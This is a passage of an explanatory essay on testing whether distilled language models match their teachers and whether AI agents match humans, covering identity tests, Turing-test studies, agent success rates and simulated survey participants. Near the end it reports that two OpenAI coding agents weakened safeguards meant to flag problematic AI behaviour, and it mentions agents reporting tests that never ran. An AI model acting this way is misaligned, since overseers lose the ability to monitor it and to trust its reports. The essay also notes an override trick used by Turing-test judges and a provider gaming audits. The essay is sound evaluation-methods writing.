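*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that needs only one response per prompt from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester generates about 100 more responses from a local copy of the model and ranks the service's response among them by how likely its tokens are under the local copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. The method requires the model's weights, and its developers had not tested it against a provider who knew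 how it worked. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and send only those to the real model, or mix responses from two models at random.

Honest providers cause a different problem, because they use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted both tests to tolerate ordinary settings such as a different sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test had any power to detect a provider that sent 10 percent of requests to a cheaper model. The company adapted the tests itself, and they were competing with its own method, but widening the range of acceptable behavior does make a small substitution harder to detect.

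API-TAIL looks for individual responses that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. For each response, it calculates

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising token $t$ is to the claimed model, $H_t$ is how surprising a token at that point should be on average, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation. If a response has an expected total surprise of 25 with a standard deviation of 5, and its actual total is 42, then $z$ is 3.4. The method first chooses the temperature that brings the scores as a whole closest to zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3.

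With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 7 percent of the time. But in one comparison it never detected an older version of the same model, even with 400 requests. It could also miss a well-distilled student, because distillation trains the student to write text to which its teacher assigns high probability.

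Identity tests are useful for checking that the teacher hasn't changed during an evaluation. They are less useful for judging a student, because with enough data they will detect a difference between nearly any student and its teacher.

### Applying the fly experiments

**Training targets.** A student's agreement with its teacher on the distillation data doesn't count as a successful prediction, just as the fly model's response to sugar didn't count as one. The test should use new questions, including kinds the distillation data didn't cover.

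If a teacher approves 95 percent of the requests in a test, a student that approves every request will agree with it 95 percent of the time. Always predicting "no effect" scored well in the fly screen for a similar reason. Testers should therefore report agreement separately for requests the teacher approved and requests it refused.

A language model's interface consists of the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software that runs the model, checks its work and tries again. A small change to the prompt can hide a trait almost completely. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. During training, the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 98 percent of responses. When the prompt called it Qwen instead,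 it mentioned them in 1 percent.

The scaffold can change the result too. In the medical study, distillation improved accuracy by 3 percentage points when each model answered once, but by 9 points when the scaffold took the most common of 64 answers. If a developer keeps adjusting the scaffold until the student succeeds, the scaffold may hide a poor match, as the digital sphinx's decoder did.

The best equivalent of the scrambled-wiring control is an equally accurate student of a different teacher. Stanton and colleagues trained such students by the same procedure, and these students often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own student did. If a teacher's own student agrees with it 86 percent of the time and the control student agrees with it 84 percent of the time, only 2 percentage points of that agreement are specific to the teacher.

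The control should be as accurate as the distilled student, because a weaker control would disagree with the teacher more just by making more mistakes. For example, *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used the same recipe with a teacher of the same size that didn't reason, and the resulting student wrote summaries no better than the untrained model's. This shows that the choice of teacher affected quality, but that student is a poor control for fidelity. The control should also get the same amount of tuning, for the reasons Liu gives for fly wiring. The dispute over adapter size in subliminal learning shows how unequal tuning can mislead.

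A student trained without a teacher is a control that is easier to run. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) distilled networks that classify particle collisions. A network with 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it.

One student can't represent every model a distillation recipe could produce, just as one fly vision model couldn't represent all fifty in its ensemble. Developers should train several students and generate new training data from the teacher for each, because Nief and colleagues found that random differences in the teacher's data affected subliminal learning much more than random differences in training.

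Further training can distinguish language models that behave alike for different reasons, much as silencing neurons does for brain models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had kept an advantage that its outputs did not show. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model also produced similar outputs, but it learned Korean slowly, as that model did.

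Tang and Yen's student models also responded differently to further training. Both preference-training methods made the students avoid harm more often, but a student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than a student of the unaltered teacher. With the more general method, the gap shrank from 17 to 7 points for Granite and only from 15 to 13 for Qwen.

Changing the instructions is an easier intervention. A tester could tell both models that a deadline has moved up or that a supervisor is watching, and compare how much their choices change. Two models that make the same choice in ordinary conditions may differ under pressure.

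Researchers with access to the weights can also switch off parts of each network. Haskins and Adams (2025) did this in *Distilled Circuits* with GPT2 and its student DistilGPT2, using the task of continuing a sequence of numbers. Removing the most important parts destroyed the ability in both models. But the student relied more heavily on fewer parts, and it lacked one that the teacher used to keep track of earlier numbers. That could make the student easier to disrupt. Since the two models' parts don't correspond one to one, such a difference is a reason to test behavior further, but doesn't by itself show that the student fails to match its teacher.

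A developer with the teacher's weights can copy the model exactly, return it to the same state before every question, and ask as many questions as the budget allows. The developer can also change or damage one copy and compare it with an intact one. Nobody can do this with a fly, which remembers earlier tests, gets thirsty and dies. AI developers therefore have less excuse than neuroscientists for small samples, missing controls or an unmeasured noise ceiling. Someone who can use the teacher only through a service loses some of this advantage, because the provider may change the model at any time.

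### A test plan

Suppose a clinic uses a large model to answer patients' questions and wants to replace it with a distilled one.

1. **Write down the claims.** The clinic decides whether it needs equal accuracy, the same answers, the same dispositions or all three. It sets a margin for each, and the prompts, tools and scaffold for the test, before seeing any results.
2. **Fix the teacher.** It saves the teacher's weights if it can. If the teacher runs on a service, the clinic sends the same few hundred prompts at the start and end of the evaluation and uses an identity test to check for changes.
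3. **Train the comparison students.** It trains at least three students of the teacher, each on newly generated data, and three students of a different teacher with the same base model, questions and amount of tuning. The two groups should be about equally accurate.
4. **Collect four sets of prompts.** One contains new medical questions from real patients. Another contains everyday requests, such as writing a story. The third contains difficult choices, for instance between finishing a task and protecting a patient. The last targets rare but dangerous mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) also recommends testing whether a student recognizes when it lacks the evidence to answer, and whether it still refuses the right requests without refusing too many others.
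5. **Run the teacher and each student twice on every prompt.** The clinic then records accuracy, agreement, the share of the teacher's mistakes that each student repeats, and errors in the reasoning.
6. **Compare with the controls.** If the teacher agrees with itself on 92 percent of prompts, its student agrees with it on 89 percent and the control student on 84 percent, the student has closed 5 of the 8 points between the control and the teacher's own consistency.
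7. **Change the interface.** The clinic repeats a smaller version of the test with a different system prompt, without the tools, and without retries or voting.
8. **Intervene.** It gives copies of the teacher and the students the same further training, such as an update on new treatment guidelines, and tests them again. It also adds pressure to the instructions, and switches off internal parts if it has the weights and the expertise.

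The clinic then judges each claim separately.

| Claim | What the student has to do |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Score within the margin on new questions, with no excess of dangerous mistakes |
| Same answers | Agree with the teacher nearly as often as the teacher agrees with itself, and more often than the control students do |
| Same dispositions | Make each kind of difficult choice about as often as the teacher, with every interface and after the same further training |

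## Testing whether an AI agent matches a human

A person remembers earlier questions, gets bored and may have a different opinion next week, whereas a developer can copy and reset a teacher model. A human is therefore a noisier reference for testing an AI agent. People who claim that an agent matches a human also often don't specify which humans they mean. The claim can mean at least three things.

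| Claim | Reference | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes for a human | People talking to the same judges | Judges pick the agent as the human about half the time |
| The agent does a job as well as a human | People who do that job | Its results are no worse than theirs, within a margin |
| The agent reproduces one particular person | That person | It gives the person's answers about as often as the person repeats them |

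The margins differ too. An employer doesn't mind if an agent does better than the staff, so a job claim needs only a lower limit. The other two claims need limits on both sides. An agent that multiplies eight-digit numbers instantly would be a good bookkeeper, but doing so in a conversation would reveal that it isn't human.

### Passing for a human

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025) analyzed 1,023 of these games in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. In each game, the judge messaged the person and the machine at the same time for up to five minutes, and a typical game had only eight messages.

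Some models received a short prompt telling them to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, usually replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a period. Software delayed the replies to imitate reading and typing. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
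|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

A model passed if judges did not choose it as the human significantly less than half the time. This again treats a nonsignificant result as a match, a problem that Jones and Bergen acknowledge. They used ELIZA to check that judges weren't just guessing. Judges usually told it apart from a person, but that shows only that they could detect a very large difference. Judges chose Llama with the persona in 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, which gives a 90 percent interval from 38 to 53 percent, so they might be noticeably better than chance at spotting it. A tester would need about 210 games to have an 80 percent chance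 of showing that a perfect imitator is within 10 percentage points of 50 percent, and about 860 to show that it is within 5.

GPT-4.5 with the persona has the opposite problem, because judges chose it as the human over the real person 73 percent of the time overall. That is impressive deception, but if the two had been indistinguishable, judges would have chosen it half the time. They noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it, so someone who reversed all their verdicts would have identified the machine 73 percent of the time.

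Whether an agent appears to match a human also depends on the baseline. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges talked to one witness at a time. They called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time and real people human 67 percent of the time. GPT-4's rate was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but 13 points below the rate for real people.

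The persona raised GPT-4.5's overall success rate from 36 to 73 percent. Jones and Bergen see little point in asking whether the model or the prompt's writers deserve the credit, since developers could train the same behavior into the model. That is fair if the claim names both the model and the prompt. But they had picked this persona because it did best in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models, and a teenager who answers in five words gives a judge little evidence. They didn't try the persona on GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much it would have helped a weaker model.

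### What judges notice

Judges mostly made small talk (61 percent of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50 percent). Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions, though few did either. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences.

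A model may be able to pass a Turing test by faking a single cue, if judges rely on one that is easy to fake. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain a pass, because the model has to seem more human than a real person in the same game, but a later Finnish study suggests that judges do rely on such cues. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, which wrote its own role prompt. They expected Finnish to expose the model, because it is less common in training data and its everyday form differs a lot from the written one. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who went by the language, especially slang, were wrong more often than right. Those who asked about memories and tastes, or probed known weaknesses of language models, did somewhat better.

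With only 36 judges, the result is imprecise. The difference between correct and incorrect verdicts was 3 percent of all verdicts, with a 90 percent interval from about −25 to 30 percent. The result also depends on who is judging. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

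An AI that passes as human in text may not do so in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues correctly 73 percent of the time. Nine AI models averaged 45 percent as judges, so these models could not have replaced the people. Better automated judges could still find differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests such judges on 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations. If a judge reliably identified GPT-4.5, that would show that the text contained a detectable difference.

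After five minutes of chat, neither a human nor an automated judge can know much about whether a witness keeps promises or would remember the conversation next month.

### Doing a person's job

In *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

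An average does not show this unevenness. Suppose an agent has those two success rates, and a human assistant completes 46 percent of each kind of task.

| Share of the job that is monitoring | Agent | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 46% |
| 39% | 46% | 46% |
| 80% | 68% | 46% |

The two look identical in the middle row, but the agent would be much worse at the first job and much better at the third. People are also better at some tasks than others, but few researchers would handle four in five monitoring tasks, fail at three in four coding tasks and be able to work on several projects at once, all night. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but this figure doesn't measure how much useful work they did.

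Comparing an agent with a person requires people's success rate on the same tasks as well as the agent's 46 percent. The hours describe only how long a person would probably need, and people also abandon tasks and make mistakes. The choice of tasks must also be fair. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to give agents only tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. Randomly assigning tasks to agents and people, and having reviewers grade the results without knowing who produced them, would solve both problems.

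The result also depends on how success is defined. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with manual review on 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects could not have used without changes. Today's agents are much better, but a score based only on automatic tests can still overstate how well an agent does the job.

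"Without human help" is another demanding part of the definition. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over a six-month period needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one hint may still save a researcher most of a day, even if it can't replace them. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This measures something different from OpenAI's 46 percent, so the two figures can't be compared.

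Much of a researcher's job is also hard to divide into tasks with a clear end. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck, and researchers at OpenAI complained about agents' research judgment. If a test contains only well-defined tasks, a good score supports a claim about those tasks, not about the job.

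### Predicting one person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate 1,052 individual Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. The team gave a language model each person's interview, survey answers or both, and asked it to answer as that person would. They withheld the person's answer to the question the model was predicting.

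Two weeks later, the participants answered everything again. They gave the same answer to 79.5 percent of the survey questions, and the team used this as the standard for the simulations. The first version of the study reported a score of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers, not that they matched 85 percent of the participants' answers.

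Dividing a method's score by people's own consistency is reasonable, but it makes weak methods look good. Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026 using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below shows how much of the gap each method closes between a rule that gives everyone the most common answer and people's own consistency.

| Method | Correct answers | Divided by own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
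|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from age, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A rule that uses no information about individual participants scores 75 percent on the scale used for the original headline result, much like always predicting "no effect" in the fly screen. The interview still helps a lot, and 67 percent of the gap is a good result. But the simulation from demographic facts, which many researchers use, was barely better than the rule. Decision trees, a much older and simpler method, scored 72.6 percent, about the same as the best simulation, though they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions.

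Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation resembled its own person or just an average American. The demographic simulation agreed with a generic simulation on 75 percent of questions and with the actual person on 61 percent. The simulation that used the interview and survey agreed with the generic one on 64 percent and with the person on 73 percent. Any study that claims to have simulated an individual should include this control.

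The simulations did worse when the task changed from stating opinions to making decisions. In the economic games, where players decide things like how much money to share, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 for the best-informed simulation. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Two hours of someone's life story therefore did not help predict what that person would do with money. (Three members of the team later cofounded a company that develops simulations of people, so it is to their credit that the paper reports this plainly.)

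### Digital twins and new questions

Other researchers have tested simulated individuals on a wider range of tasks, with less success. A project published in 2025 collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people so that researchers could build "digital twins" of them. Peng and colleagues then tested such twins in 19 preregistered studies. According to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the twins' responses correlated with the real people's at an average of only 0.20 across 164 outcomes. The twins did only modestly better than a language model with no information about the person.

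That looks much worse than 72.8 percent, partly because the measures differ. A correlation measures how well the model tracks differences between people, whereas a model can raise its accuracy just by predicting what most people say. Park and colleagues' best simulation also had an easier task, because it predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey rather than predicting behavior in a new study.

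The diary-trained language model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is an extreme case, because it imitates its writer well until someone asks about an event the diary leaves out. A tester could measure this by asking both the model and the writer 100 questions about events in the diary and 100 about events that only the writer's family could confirm. Suppose the model gets 90 of the first set right and the writer gets 85, so a test based on the diary alone would rank the model above the writer. On the second set, the writer gets 70 right and admits forgetting the rest, while the model gets 5 right and invents the other 95 answers.

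Park and colleagues' data would allow a similar comparison. The interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and some basis for inferring answers to about another four in ten. For the remaining half, a simulation has to rely mostly on what similar people think. Scoring the three groups of questions separately would show how much of the simulation's accuracy comes from information about the individual.

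Friends can ask about shared memories, which makes them much tougher judges than strangers. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitates one of them using ten years of personal messages, and tested it on 20 of that person's friends and colleagues. When the judge had to choose between the system and a friend pretending to be the author, the system won 7 of 10 rounds. Against the real author, it lost 13 of 20. A friend is a good control because a friend knows the author but, like the system, has to imitate them.

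The team calls these results only suggestive. The 95 percent interval for the author's success rate runs from 43 to 82 percent, so the judges may have been guessing or may have been quite good. The game also leaves out the diary test. Players discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, because a question such as "What did I give you for your birthday?" would end the game at once. This improves the game but removes the easiest way to tell a person from an imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe another study, in which judges ranked possible replies. In that study, imitations built from ten years of private messages did far better with strangers than with acquaintances.

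### Changing the task

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur to predict people's choices in general rather than to copy individuals. They trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. They also reported that it still worked when they changed a task's story or structure, which is much better evidence than another test on familiar tasks.

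One of those experiments is the two-step task. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. On either planet, the player makes a second choice and may win a reward. After a win that followed an unusual flight, someone who plans ahead will switch ships to get back to that planet, while someone who acts from habit will pick the same ship again. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which is critical of Centaur, notes that when the model played by itself, its games showed about the same mix of planning and habit as people's. This is a fairly demanding match on the distribution of behavior, because each of Centaur's choices affected what it faced next.

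A network can learn a computation that nobody wrote into it, so Centaur might plan even though, as its critics point out, it has no explicit mechanism for planning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more broadly that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them, so a good fit is weak evidence about how people think. A control would be to train the same language model on choices from an artificial player that follows rules no human uses. If it predicted that player equally well, its accuracy on people would reflect the training method, much as the digital sphinx's walk reflected its decoder.

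Another approach is to change the task so that a person would obviously behave differently. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose a particular option. A person would follow the instruction, but Centaur tended to keep giving the answers that people had given in the original experiment. It would be reasonable to defend Centaur on the grounds that nothing in its training resembled such an instruction, but the claim would then have to be narrowed from modeling human cognition to predicting choices in experiments like those it learned from.

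### Differences that build up over time

Most of these tests start each question from the person's real history, but an agent that acts for someone creates its own history. Suppose an email assistant makes the same decision as its owner 95 percent of the time. If its decisions are independent, the chance that it matches the owner on 20 messages in a row is 36 percent. After the first mismatch, the other person may send a reply that the owner would never have received.

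The same arithmetic applies to jobs. An agent with a 46 percent chance of success at each of five tasks in a row would complete all of them unaided about 2 percent of the time. But feedback can also correct errors. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly started in the wrong direction and still found nearly every odor, because it kept adjusting its path. An agent that checks its own work could do much better than 2 percent, and one that misreads its own results could do worse. The only way to find out is to have the agent and the person each work through a whole project, or a month of correspondence, and compare the results.

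Some failures matter more than average performance, so testers should list them before testing. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. An agent can do that and still finish its task, so its success rate might not reveal it. An employer who wants an agent to match a careful engineer should separately count actions that engineer would almost never take, such as disabling a monitor or reporting a test that never ran.

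Testers should also write down where they expect a match to fail. Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that judges would detect the model in Finnish. Because they had good reasons to expect this, the model's success is more informative than another pass in English would have been, even with so few judges.

### When matching outputs is enough

Many users will say they care only whether an agent's output is right, and for a lot of work they are correct. Someone who needs an invoice translated or a bug fixed can check the result, and it doesn't matter whether the agent reached it as a person would. Matching outputs is enough when the agent will face the same kinds of input as in the test, someone can catch its mistakes before they do harm, and nobody will rely on it to explain how a person thinks.

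Simulated survey participants meet these conditions for some purposes but not others. They are useful for finding confusing questions before a survey goes out, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. They are a poor way to decide how many people an experiment needs. Park and colleagues' best simulations exaggerated the effects in the five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 390 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A researcher who trusted a simulation that exaggerated this effect 4.9 times, to 0.98, would recruit about 17 per group and have about a 9 percent chance of detecting the real effect.

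Wellyanto and colleagues imagine a chat program that would let grandchildren ask for a grandparent's advice long after the grandparent has died. The program would fail every condition. The grandchildren would ask about situations their grandparent never faced, nobody could check the answers, and the advice would matter to them because they believed their grandparent would have given it.
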